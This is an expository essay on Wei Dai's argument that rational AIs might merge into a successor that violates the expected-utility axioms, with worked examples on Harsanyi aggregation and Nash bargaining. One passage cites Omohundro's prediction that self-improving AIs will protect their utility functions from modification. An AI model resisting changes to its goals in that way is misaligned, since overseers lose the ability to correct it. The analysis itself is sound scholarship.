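# Does rational agency need a broader definition of rationality than standard decision theory gives?

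## The claim and the theory it questions

In standard decision theory, a rational agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and utilities to the ways things might turn out, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and chooses whatever maximizes expected utility. This is the orthodox formal account of rational choice in economics and much of philosophy, and some AI researchers also use it to predict how very capable machines will behave. In September 2008 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, posted an objection titled *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* on SL4, a mailing list about the prospect of superhuman AI. Dai (2008) argued that two AIs that are rational by the standard theory can refuse to merge into a third AI that is also rational by that theory, yet agree to merge into one that is irrational by it. If so, he suggested, there is little reason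 to expect advanced AIs to fit the theory, and philosophy needs "an expanded definition of what rationality is".

### Trading or merging

The puzzle grew out of a post from that July, Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), about how AIs might cooperate. Two corporations that stand to gain from working together can either trade or merge. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging removes some of those costs but adds agency costs, the losses an organisation suffers because the people who run it have interests of their own. Either option can be better for corporations, but Dai thought AIs would find merging much more attractive.

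In Dai's proposal, two AIs jointly build a third, whose goal is a weighted average of theirs, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The third AI is their successor, and they are its principals, the agents on whose behalf it acts. Each principal only has to check once, during construction, that the successor will pursue the agreed goal. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what source code an already running AI contains. After the check, there is nobody left to bargain with and no contract to enforce. Unlike a hired manager, the successor has no private interests that anyone must guard against.

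Dai suggested that a society of AIs might merge into a singleton, a single agent acting for all of them. Minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves might get the same result by adopting a common goal, if someone they trust verifies and enforces the agreement. That process could stall when only two blocs remain, because there would be no third party to enforce an agreement between them. He was still writing about the idea in 2019, when he judged it likely in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs will coordinate much more easily than people can, for example by combining their utility functions.

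A closing note in the July post, for "nit-picking decision theorists", gave the exact recipe. The successor maximizes expected utility under a linear combination of its principals' probabilities and a linear combination of their utilities, and is therefore rational by the standard theory. Less than eight weeks later, Dai had found two cases where the recipe fails. In the first, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. In the second, two AIs hold different confident guesses about the combination of a safe. In each case, at least one principal can foresee what the successor would do and would rather not merge.

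### The standard theory

The theory starts from an agent's preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure outcome is a lottery with only one possible outcome. Lotteries can have other lotteries as outcomes, in which case only the overall probabilities of the final outcomes matter.

Utility is a number that expresses how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another, and we can measure it with lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. If we set Cardiff's utility at 1 and Amsterdam's at 0, we can find Bangkok's by offering the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities, and adjusting the chances until the traveller prefers neither offer. If that happens when the lottery gives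 a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. This is also the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability (3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0).

The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 puts Bangkok at 4 without changing anything about the traveller. The utilities of two agents therefore share no common scale. Two travellers with identical numbers may differ enormously in how much they care, since one may long to visit Cardiff while the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. So when two AIs merge by building a successor to maximize a weighted average of their utilities, the theory doesn't determine the weights, and they have to settle them by bargaining.

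In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic justification for ranking lotteries by expected utility, using four axioms about preference. In these axioms, X ≿ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and pX + (1 − p)Z is the lottery that yields X with probability p and otherwise Z.

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
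- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and some other lottery between X and Z is worse than Y.
- Independence: for any lotteries X, Y and Z, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, X ≿ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≿ pY + (1 − p)Z.

Their theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function by which the agent always ranks lotteries in order of expected utility. The agent need not calculate expected utilities, as long as its preferences match that order. The theorem does not establish whether an agent ought to satisfy the axioms, which requires a separate argument. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives one for each axiom, mostly based on series of trades that would leave an agent that violates the axiom with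 a sure and avoidable loss.

The continuity axiom can seem strange at first, because someone can violate it without seeming irrational. An example is a person who would like a second candy bar but would accept no risk of sudden death, however small, to get it. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, is that the same person would accept a small risk of death by crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

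Dai's first case depends on the independence axiom. Suppose the traveller, who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, can choose between two raffle tickets. One offers an even chance of a holiday in Cardiff, the other an even chance of a holiday in Bangkok, and a losing ticket means staying at home. By independence, the traveller must prefer the Cardiff ticket. The chance of staying at home is the same on both tickets, so it does not affect the comparison, however much or little the traveller minds staying at home.

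People readily violate independence, even though it sounds obvious. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers a million dollars for sure to an even chance of three million, because the gamble might leave them with nothing, but who also prefers a one-in-three chance of three million to a two-in-three chance of one million. The second pair is the first with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each option, so independence requires anyone who prefers the sure million to prefer the two-in-three chance of one million as well.

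Dai needed a different consequence of the axiom, which is that no agent who satisfies it can strictly prefer a coin toss between A and B to both A and B. The proof takes two lines. By completeness one of the two is at least as good as the other, so call that one A:

A ≿ B, so by independence, mixing each side half and half with A, ½A + ½A ≿ ½B + ½A.

The left-hand side is simply A, so A ≿ ½A + ½B, and the toss is no better than A.

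The utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of A and B, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. If A and B are equally good, the toss is exactly as good as either, and an agent may toss a coin if it likes. But it may not hold that tossing is better than taking A and also better than taking B.

A condition weaker than independence is enough to rule out ranking a gamble above both of its possible results. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1965 version of expected utility theory replaces independence with averaging, on which no prospect can be strictly better or strictly worse than all the ways in which it might come true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, averaging does not directly conflict with the famous choices that people use against independence, of which Gustafsson's case of the millions is a variant. An agent that strictly prefers the toss therefore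 departs further from orthodox theory than an ordinary person who is nervous about losing a sure million.

So far the probabilities have been given with the lotteries, as in a casino, but most decisions don't come with known probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit may have weather statistics, but has to judge how far they apply to that day. Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases in 1954. His agent ranks acts, and each act yields some outcome in each possible state of the world. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella yields a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, they fix both a utility function and a unique set of probabilities, and the agent ranks acts by the resulting expected utility. Preferences can reveal probabilities because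 someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than if it lands tails must think heads more likely.

Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure thing principle, under which an agent comparing acts should ignore any state in which they lead to the same outcome. He also required that the ranking of outcomes not depend on which state is true. Lemonade seems to break this rule because it is nicer in hot weather. The standard fix is to include the weather in the outcome, so that "lemonade on a hot day" and "lemonade on a cold day" are different outcomes.

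Under Bayes' rule, an agent that learns E should set its new probability for any hypothesis H equal to its old probability for H given E. Suppose someone thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and then sees it land heads. A two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads, so the probability that the coin is two-headed should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. The starting figure of 1/2 is the person's prior. The axioms leave priors almost entirely open, and they leave goals open too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theory a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. By this standard, an AI that wants only paperclips can be perfectly rational, and so can two AIs that look at the same lock and reach different confident guesses, as long as each is internally consistent.

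### The argument in steps

An AI of this kind agrees to a proposed merger only if its own expected utility from merging is at least as high as from staying apart. It makes this judgement ex ante, before anyone knows how things will turn out, and an ex post judgement, made afterwards, can differ. Suppose outcome A gives the first principal everything it wants (utility 1) and the second nothing (utility 0), and outcome B does the reverse. Ex ante, a fair coin toss between A and B is worth ½ to each principal. Ex post, one principal has everything and the other has nothing, just as if the successor had picked A or B outright.

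If A, B and the toss are the only options, all three are Pareto-optimal: no available change would make one principal better off without making the other worse off. Pareto-optimality therefore gives no reason to choose the toss over the other two. The principals may still have a reason, because whichever of them would get nothing can refuse to join. But a successor that satisfies the axioms cannot share a strict preference for the toss.

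With that in place, Dai's reasoning comes to this:

1. In some situations, agents that satisfy the standard axioms would refuse every successor that also satisfies them.
2. In the same situations, they would accept some successor that violates the axioms.
3. What rational agents would knowingly adopt as their successor cannot be ruled out as irrational.
4. So the standard axioms rule out agents that are not irrational, and a definition of rationality built on them is too narrow.

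Dai argued for the first two premises by example. He never stated the third, though he put "irrational" in quotation marks when he applied it to the merged AI. Without a premise like the third, his examples would show only that rational agents sometimes have a use for an irrational one.

The first premise is very strong because it covers every successor that satisfies the axioms. A single such successor that both principals would accept is enough to defeat an example, so showing that the obvious method of averaging fails is not enough. The second premise needs only one unorthodox successor per example, but that successor must actually violate the axioms, not just appear to under a careless description of what it cares about.

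Dai's post is less clear about how far the definition of rationality should expand. It ends by suggesting that standard decision theory seems to have developed as a model of individuals, or a guide for them, whereas an AI may have to represent the beliefs and interests of a group, either because it resulted from a merger or because its designers intended it from the start to benefit many people. One could accept this and keep the axioms for individuals, adding a separate account for agents that act for several parties, or one could conclude that the axioms were never requirements of rationality for anyone. The numbered argument supports either conclusion.

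AI researchers usually have a different kind of loosening in mind from either of these options. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, found no single agreed definition of a rational agent in their field, and they set out four goals distinguished by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A perfectly rational agent maximizes expected utility with every act. An agent with calculative rationality would eventually find the best act, though perhaps too late to use it. Bounded rationality means settling for an option that is good enough, and bounded optimality means doing as well as any agent could with the same computing resources. The last three are concessions to limited time or computing power. Dai's AIs are not held back by either limit, and they refuse to build an orthodox successor because they can work out exactly what it would do.

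### Requirement and prediction

Dai drew two conclusions in one sentence, and they need separate treatment. The normative conclusion is that an agent can violate the standard axioms without being irrational. The predictive conclusion is that advanced AIs may well not satisfy those axioms.

In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of a book by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, Buchak (2009) noted that people use decision theory to guide their own choices, while theorists use it to assess, predict and explain the choices of others. The predictive use was prominent in writing about AI just before Dai's post. In a talk on the site Self-Aware Systems (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro said that one predicts a rational agent by looking for the actions that most increase its expected utility, then asked why a self-improving AI should fit that description. An abstract posted on the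 site that November gave his view that such systems will strive to approximate rational economic behaviour, and that this will lead almost all of them to protect their utility functions from modification.

In a later post, *there are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley pointed out that people tend to draw different conclusions from the same arguments for the axioms. People outside the AI safety community usually conclude that agents are rationally required to satisfy an axiom, while people inside it conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it.

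Dai's normative and predictive conclusions depend on different assumptions. The normative conclusion requires the third premise, but it doesn't require any AI to merge with another, or even to exist, because it concerns what rational agents would accept if they had the choice. The predictive conclusion doesn't require the third premise. If AIs would in fact build a successor that violates the axioms and hand power to it, then we should expect such successors, whether or not they deserve to be called rational. But this conclusion does depend on assumptions about the future, for example that separate AIs of comparable power will exist, that they will be able to inspect what they build together, and that their differences will resemble the ones in Dai's examples. Those assumptions could be false even if he is right about rationality. Engineers might build a single system that maximizes expected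 utility, and it might never meet an equal to merge with.

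## Two agents with different goals

In Dai's first example, one AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. Another AI has the same utility function with staples in place of paperclips. They cannot both succeed, because that would require 120% of the accessible universe. But they can both fail, for instance by fighting a war that devastates them both or by converting half the universe each, so they can gain from cooperating.

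The 60% threshold rules out the most obvious compromise, which is to divide the universe. An even split is worth nothing to either AI, so they can share only the chance of winning. If each AI's utility were instead the square root of its share, an even split would give each a utility of about 0.71, compared with an expected utility of 0.5 from a coin toss for the whole universe. A successor that maximized the sum of the two utilities would then choose the even split without being told to.

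### Why the usual successor fails

Dai gave no probabilities of success, so the ones here are only illustrative. If the AIs pool their resources, they can reach the paperclip threshold with probability 0.90 by making only paperclips, or the staple threshold with probability 0.85 by making only staples. We can write each prospect as a pair of expected utilities, with the paperclip AI's first, which gives (0.90, 0) for paperclips and (0, 0.85) for staples.

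A successor that gives the two utility functions equal weight always makes paperclips, because 0.90 is greater than 0.85. The staple AI can predict this, so it refuses to hand over everything it owns for no chance of getting staples. A successor that tossed a fair coin between the two goals would give the paperclip AI 0.45 and the staple AI 0.425.

Whether that is good enough depends on what happens without a merger. Dai thought an AI should agree only if the merger gave it close to a 50% chance, which fits two equally strong AIs that see little risk of ruining each other. Suppose instead that war would give each side a 30% chance of winning, with a 40% chance that nobody wins. The paperclip AI will then accept any coin that picks paperclips at least a third of the time, and the staple AI will accept any coin that picks paperclips no more than about 65% of the time. Both prefer many of these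 coins to fighting, but the staple AI still refuses the equal-weight successor.

Perhaps the weights are wrong. Let the successor put weight w on the paperclip AI's utility and 1 − w on the staple AI's. It is indifferent between the two goals when

0.90w = 0.85(1 − w), which gives w = 0.85/1.75 ≈ 0.486.

If w is above 0.486, the successor always makes paperclips, and if w is below 0.486, it always makes staples. At exactly 0.486, paperclips and staples both score about 0.437, and so does every coin toss between them. The principals could add a rule that breaks ties by tossing a fair coin. The resulting successor satisfies all the axioms and delivers (0.45, 0.425), so on a strict reading there is an orthodox successor that both would accept.

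The coin toss is fragile because the successor's indifference permits it without requiring it. If the estimate for paperclips rises from 0.90 to 0.91 after the merger, the tie breaks and the successor makes paperclips for certain. If tossing the coin lowers expected utility even slightly, the successor skips the toss. Principals who want a reliable toss would want a successor that strictly prefers tossing to pursuing either goal for certain, but the independence axiom forbids that preference.

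### Harsanyi's theorem

The principals might give the successor a utility function that isn't a weighted sum, such as the product of their utilities or the utility of whichever principal does worse. Neither works here, because at most one AI reaches its threshold, so both functions equal 0 in every final outcome. A successor with either goal would be indifferent even to a war that ruined everyone.

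A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 explains why such attempts go wrong. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives a modern statement of it for a fixed, finite group of individuals and a finite set of outcomes. There are three assumptions:

- Each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
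- The overall ranking of lotteries, which for a merger is the successor's ranking, satisfies them too.
- If every individual finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, then A is at least as good overall. If, in addition, some individual finds A strictly better, then A is strictly better overall. This is the strong ex ante Pareto condition.

It follows that the overall ranking orders lotteries by the expected sum of the individuals' utilities, if we choose a suitable scale for each individual. The unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so choosing the scales amounts to choosing a positive weight for each individual.

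According to the guide *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Harsanyi's 1955 paper assumed a weaker version of the Pareto condition, which requires the overall ranking to be indifferent whenever every individual is. The overall utility function is then a weighted sum of the individual ones plus a constant (Mongin 1994). This version does not determine the signs of the weights, so a successor could count one principal's success as a loss, which the strong condition rules out.

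We can represent each lottery as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities for the two principals. The successor must be indifferent between lotteries at the same point, so its utility can depend only on the coordinates. If we mix two lotteries half and half, the mixture lies halfway between their points, and by expected utility theory the successor values it halfway between the two. The same holds for every other proportion and every other pair of points, so the successor's utility changes at a steady rate along every straight line. It is therefore a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, and the strong Pareto condition makes both weights positive.

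Greaves sorts the objections to Harsanyi into technical worries about the theorem, doubts about its assumptions, and doubts about whether its utilities measure well-being. The last of these, which the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark pressed, matters for defending utilitarianism as an ethical theory. It doesn't affect a merger, because the AIs want to know whether they will get what they want and don't need a measure of welfare. The doubts about the assumptions are more relevant. One is the economist Peter Diamond's objection that an overall ranking should be able to favour a fair lottery. Another is that ex ante Pareto conditions give individuals' views too much authority. Principals who can veto the merger are unlikely to find this persuasive, since they have every reason to reject a design if both expect to do better under another. If one assumption has to be dropped, the natural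 choice is that the successor itself obeys the axioms, which is the one Dai wanted to drop.

### Curves, corners and straight lines

We can plot the options on a graph, with the paperclip AI's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the staple AI's on the vertical axis. Paperclips are at (0.90, 0) and staples are at (0, 0.85). Coin tosses between them fill in the straight line connecting these two points. War, at (0.3, 0.3), lies below this line. The Pareto-optimal points form the Pareto frontier, which is the upper right-hand edge of the region of available points. Here, the frontier is the line from paperclips to staples.

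Each choice of weights corresponds to a set of parallel lines sloping down to the right, and the weighted sum is constant along each one. Lines further out have larger sums, so the successor chooses the point where the region touches the outermost line that it reaches.

Conversely, every Pareto-optimal point maximizes some weighted sum, although at the ends of the frontier one weight may have to be zero. The points above and to the right of a Pareto-optimal point would be better for both principals, so none of them lies in the region of available points. That region has no dents, because a coin toss between any two available points is also available. The set of better points has no dents either, and a straight line can always separate two shapes without dents that don't overlap. This line passes through the Pareto-optimal point, and its slope gives weights for which no available point scores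 higher. *A fungibility theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong that credits the result to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, applies it to whole policies. Two policies can be mixed by choosing one at random at the start, so the region of policies also has no dents.

The argument depends on being able to toss coins. Abram Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, illustrates this with three actions worth (1, 10), (2, 2) and (10, 1). Demski first treats the two numbers as an action's value in two possible worlds, then applies the same geometry to people. Without coin tosses, (2, 2) is Pareto-optimal because no other action is better for both sides, but it never has the highest weighted average, since one of the lopsided actions always scores at least 5.5. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the lopsided actions gives each side an expected value of 5.5, so (2, 2) is no longer Pareto-optimal.

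How useful the weights are depends on the shape of the frontier. Where it curves, each slope touches it at one point, so the weights determine exactly what the successor should do. At a corner, a range of slopes touches the same point, so small errors in the weights do no harm. On a straight stretch, a single slope touches every point, so the weights don't determine which point the successor should choose. For example, the fair toss at (0.45, 0.425) maximizes the same weighted sum as (0.90, 0), although the principals care very much which of these they get.

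### Tossing the coin first

The main reply to Dai is that the AIs can toss a coin themselves before building the successor. They use a coin they both trust, then build an ordinary expected utility maximizer for whichever goal wins. With a fair coin, the two sides' prospects are again (0.45, 0.425), and the successor satisfies all the axioms.

This lottery over successors works far beyond the paperclip case. In the comments on Demski's post, cousin_it described how merging AIs with bounded utility functions U and V could reach any point on the Pareto frontier. Maximizing a weighted sum of U and V reaches the "pointy" parts. Adding a tie-breaker, such as maximizing U + V and then U among the options that tie, reaches some points at the edges of flat parts. To reach the rest, the merging process chooses at random which of these goals to give the successor. jessicata asked why the tie-breaker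 was necessary, since every point on a flat face is a mixture of its corners. The answer was that a flat part may run smoothly into a curve and so have no corner at its end. If the frontier has finitely many corners, weighted sums and random choice are enough without the tie-breaker.

So two AIs that agree about the probabilities never need an unorthodox successor to get a Pareto-optimal deal. Dai's first premise, that they would refuse every orthodox successor, is still true in a rather technical sense, because one of them will refuse any orthodox successor named in advance. But both will accept a procedure that is certain to produce an orthodox successor. They might be equally happy with an unorthodox one that tossed the coin internally. That supports a new definition of rationality much more weakly than a case in which only an unorthodox successor would be acceptable.

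A defender of Dai can answer that the coin only moves the irrationality into the merging process. Between the agreement and the toss, the AIs have committed their assets to an arrangement that will not simply make paperclips or simply make staples. If we treat this arrangement as an agent, it ranks the toss above both possible results, which no orthodox agent can do.

But there is little reason to treat it as an agent, because the two principals explain everything it does. The paperclip AI ranks paperclips first, the toss next and staples last, and the staple AI has the opposite ranking. Each vetoes the other's favourite, which leaves the toss. Neither ranking violates independence, which constrains a single agent's preferences. Similarly, two people who toss a coin for the last slice of cake have not made a mistake about lotteries, either separately or together. The pair counts as irrational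 only if we give it a single set of preferences before it has merged. The example therefore supports Dai's suggestion at the end of the post, that a theory made for individuals may not suit groups, more than the claim that rational AIs would build an irrational one.

The AIs could even build the successor before the toss and give it a utility function that depends on the coin. It would get 1 util for reaching the paperclip threshold on heads, or 1 util for reaching the staple threshold on tails. Following the coin then has an expected utility of 0.875, compared with 0.45 for always making paperclips and 0.425 for always making staples. The successor therefore strictly prefers to follow the coin, and still would if the estimate for paperclips rose to 0.91. Its utility is state-dependent, which Savage's axioms don't allow, but it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms as long as the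 coin's result counts as part of the outcome. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to it, because its utility depends on how the coin lands and neither principal's does. So even a single successor can reliably act on the toss without violating independence.

Tossing the coin first has practical drawbacks. Both AIs have to trust the coin, and the loser has a strong incentive to break the deal once it sees the result. An early toss also decides which goal they pursue before they have learned anything about which would be easier to achieve.

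### When nobody knows which goal will be easier

Dai's staple AI refuses the equal-weight successor because it already knows the chances of success. Suppose instead that the AIs know only that one goal will have a 0.9 chance of success and the other 0.5, and that each goal is equally likely to be the one with the higher chance. The successor will find out which goal that is before it has to choose one.

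A successor that maximizes the plain sum of the two utilities will pursue whichever goal turns out to be easier. Paperclips and staples are each the easier goal half the time, and the easier goal has a 0.9 chance of success, so each AI's overall chance is 0.45. If the AIs instead toss a coin early, the successor pursues the winner's goal even if it turns out to be the harder one. Its average chance of success is 0.7, and each AI has a 0.5 chance of winning the toss, so each AI's overall chance is 0.35.

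| Arrangement | Paperclip AI | Staple AI |
|---|---|---|
| Always paperclips | 0.70 | 0 |
| Always staples | 0 | 0.70 |
| Early fair coin | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Plain sum, after learning which goal is easier | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Here both principals do better with the usual orthodox successor than with the coin, and this doesn't depend on a tie. The frontier now has a corner at (0.45, 0.45), and any weight on paperclips between about 0.36 and 0.64 leads to the same behaviour. Like the coin, the evidence gives each principal a real chance of winning because neither can predict it, but it also directs the resources to where they are most likely to succeed.

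The plain sum isn't always enough. Suppose paperclips have an 80% chance of being the easier goal. The equal-weight successor then gives (0.72, 0.18), so a staple AI that expects a 30% chance from war will refuse it. Tossing a fair coin between this successor and one that only makes staples gives (0.36, 0.38), which both AIs prefer to war. This is also better than tossing a coin between a pure paperclip maximizer and a pure staple maximizer. If we weight that coin so that the paperclip AI still gets 0.36, the staple AI gets only about 0.33. So a coin toss can still be useful, but the best lottery may include a compromise successor as one of its outcomes.

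With more possible situations, the frontier gains more corners and the straight stretches between them get shorter. In the limit it becomes a smooth curve. Suppose the chance of success for paperclips is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the chance for staples is 1 minus that. Equal weights give each AI 0.375, and a weight of 0.6 on paperclips gives the paperclip AI 0.42 and the staple AI 0.32. Every small change in the weights produces a small change in the deal, so the AIs can bargain over weights alone, without a coin. An early fair coin would give them only 0.25 each.

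Dai's first case therefore depends on rather special conditions. The goals must be all-or-nothing, or at least such that dividing resources gains nothing, and the principals must know in advance almost exactly how their prospects compare. AIs that merge for a long and uncertain future are more likely to face a frontier with many corners, where maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities can give both a reasonable share.

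### Nash bargaining

The frontier shows which deals are worth considering, but the AIs still have to choose one. The best-known proposal comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. Each side works out what it would get without a deal. Call these fallbacks d₁ and d₂. The two sides then choose the available option, tosses included, that maximizes the product of their gains:

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

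Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The result must be Pareto-optimal. Parties in identical positions must get the same. The zero and unit of each party's utility scale must make no difference. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen must leave the result unchanged. The condition on scales makes the rule attractive for a merger, because the two AIs' utilities have no common scale. Doubling one AI's utilities doubles every product, so the same option still has the highest product.

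In the case where the AIs know that the chances are 0.90 and 0.85, suppose war would give each side 0.3. A coin that picks paperclips 49% of the time then maximizes the product, and the deal is worth about (0.44, 0.43). If the paperclip AI is stronger and war would give (0.5, 0.2), the coin picks paperclips 66% of the time, and the deal is worth about (0.59, 0.29). Nash's rule gives more to the side with more bargaining power, and it does not guarantee that the result is fair in any wider sense.

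Both deals lie on the frontier, so both maximize a weighted sum of the two agents' utilities, but this doesn't show that Nash bargainers are expected utility maximizers. In a comment on Demski's post, jessicata objected that a Pareto-optimal outcome "can be rationalized" as maximizing a weighted sum, which doesn't mean that maximizing one could have generated it. Demski, whose post had used the geometry to argue for weighted sums, basically agreed. Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, calls the weighted sum a "post-hoc" interpretation and explains how to work out from the outcome alone how much each party counted. This method recovers very little on a straight frontier, because every deal there gives the same weights. They are 0.486 and 0.514 for both the deal between equals and the deal that favours the paperclip AI, and they would be the same if the staple AI had got nothing.

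A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* took the objection further. A way of making decisions has to work for different sets of options, and Nash's rule may need different weights for each set. Suppose the fallbacks are zero and the AIs bargain first over chances of 0.90 and 0.85, then over chances of 0.5 and 0.9. Nash's rule gives a fair coin both times. But the coin is optimal only if the weight on paperclips is 0.486 in the first case and 0.643 in the second, so no single weighted sum can account for both decisions. The AIs also have to find the bargain before they can work out the weights, so the commenter asked why anyone would then build an expected utility maximizer to redo the calculation.

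The post's author answered that if the parties have probabilities for the sets of options they will face, they can choose one policy for all of them, and any Pareto-optimal choice among such policies maximizes a fixed weighted sum. The commenter replied that different priors would still lead to different weights, so the sum doesn't reproduce the bargaining procedure in general. That is true, but the case of the unknown easier goal shows how much the author's point can matter. If the AIs wait to learn which goal is easier and then apply Nash's rule with fallbacks of zero, they toss a fair coin whichever goal it is, and each has an overall chance of 0.35. If they apply the rule to policies before they learn anything, it selects the corner at (0.45, 0.45), and a successor that simply maximizes the equally weighted sum will carry out that policy.

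The AIs could also build a successor that itself ranks lotteries by the product of the principals' expected gains. With chances of 0.90 and 0.85 and fallbacks of zero, this successor scores paperclips at 0, staples at 0 and the fair toss at about 0.19. It strictly prefers the toss, so it violates independence and is a clear example of the unorthodox successor that Dai's second premise requires. *Geometric UDT* (2025) proposes a similar rule for a single agent, which chooses the policy that maximizes the product of gains across its hypotheses about the world, much as if each hypothesis were a principal. In the paperclip case, though, the principals gain nothing by building such an agent, because it gives them expected gains of 0.45 and 0.425, the same as they would get by tossing a coin and building an ordinary maximizer for the winner.

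## Two agents with different beliefs

In Dai's second example, the two AIs have different priors. They find an alien artefact that looks like a safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they can try to open it the next day for $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 utils and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. Before then, they have to decide whether to merge.

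If the two AIs, Red and Blue, stay apart, each pays a dollar to try its own guess on the safe and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils, more than the 2 it would get by spending the dollar elsewhere. A successor with the average of their priors would give each guess a probability of 0.45, so it would expect only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 utils from trying one and would leave the safe shut. Dai concluded that the AIs, knowing this, would refuse to merge.

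### What the example assumes

The figure of 0.45 requires each AI to give the other's guess almost no chance. This matters little, because each AI has only 10% probability left after its own guess. Even if all of that went to the other's guess, the average would be 0.5, and trying a guess would be worth 1.5.

Ownership matters much more. Suppose the AIs had the same goals, so that Red didn't care which of them had the dollars or the contents. Red would then see Blue's guess as a wasted dollar. It would expect 2.7 utils in total if they stayed apart and 4 from a successor that put both dollars to their other use, so it would welcome the merger, and so would Blue. Or suppose that each AI cared only about its own dollar but both could enjoy the contents, such as a file they could copy. A successor that added up their utilities would value the contents at 6 utils and a guess at 0.45 × 6 = 2.7,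 so it would make both guesses. The example therefore works only if neither a dollar nor the contents can benefit both AIs at once. The natural reading is that whichever AI guesses right keeps the contents.

The AIs must also pay for both guesses before they see the result of either. Otherwise, some orthodox successors would try one guess and then, if it failed, the other. Suppose a successor gave Red's guess a probability of 0.6 and Blue's 0.4. It would try Red's first. If that opened the safe, the successor would have the contents and a spare dollar, worth 5 utils. If not, it would be certain of Blue's guess and would spend the other dollar on it, leaving it with the contents alone, worth 3 utils. Its expected utility would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 utils, compared with 4 for leaving the safe alone. Both AIs could accept this successor if it gave the contents to whichever of them had guessed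 right.

Under these assumptions, the example is stronger than Dai made it, because the problem doesn't depend on averaging. Whatever its prior, a successor will pay for a guess only if it gives that guess a probability of at least 2/3, since 2/3 × 3 = 2. Changing the weights on the two AIs' utilities makes no difference, because the successor can give the AI it favours either the contents or whatever a dollar buys. The two guesses can't both be right, so they can't both have a probability of at least 2/3, and no orthodox successor will try both.

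Tossing a coin before the merger doesn't help either, although it solved the paperclip case. If the AIs toss a coin to decide whose prior the successor gets, it will try the winner's guess and leave the loser with a dollar's worth of something else. The winner expects 2.7 utils and the loser 2, so before the toss each expects 2.35. If a successor tries at most one guess, the two AIs' expected utilities, each calculated from its own beliefs, add up to at most 4.7. They add up to 5.4 if the AIs stay apart, so no lottery over orthodox successors can give both AIs 2.7.

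Both AIs would accept a successor that tried both guesses and gave the contents to whichever AI was right. That successor would act as if two incompatible guesses each had a probability of at least 2/3, which violates Savage's axioms. So Dai's first two premises hold here without the loopholes of the paperclip case. One possible exception is that a successor with state-dependent utility might still count as orthodox by a looser standard. The AIs could avoid the problem by merging a day later or by leaving the safe out of the deal, but those remedies would help less if the AIs expected to disagree about many things for a long time.

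### The general impossibility

Dai's method from July 2008 was to average the principals' probabilities and, separately, their utilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, had already studied every procedure in which the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. They assumed that the group adopts any belief its members all share, and that its choices are always Pareto-optimal by the members' own expectations. They proved that only a dictatorial procedure for beliefs, in which the group adopts one member's probabilities, meets these conditions.

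Two AIs that merge once don't need a procedure that works for every possible pair. They could design a successor to fit their own beliefs and goals, perhaps without treating beliefs separately from goals. But Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish ruled out much of this approach in 1989. They considered two particular agents who differ in both probabilities and utilities, and showed that the only expected utility rankings that agree with every strict preference the two agents share are the agents' own.

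Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended this approach to any number of individuals who satisfy Savage's axioms, again with their beliefs and goals fixed in advance. The group's ranking must satisfy the axioms too. If it must also share every strict preference the individuals all have, then the group's probabilities or its utilities must be those of one individual. Under the strong Pareto condition, no such ranking exists unless the individuals have identical probabilities or identical utilities. Both results assume that the individuals' probabilities or utilities are sufficiently independent of one another. Without that assumption, a compromise sometimes exists.

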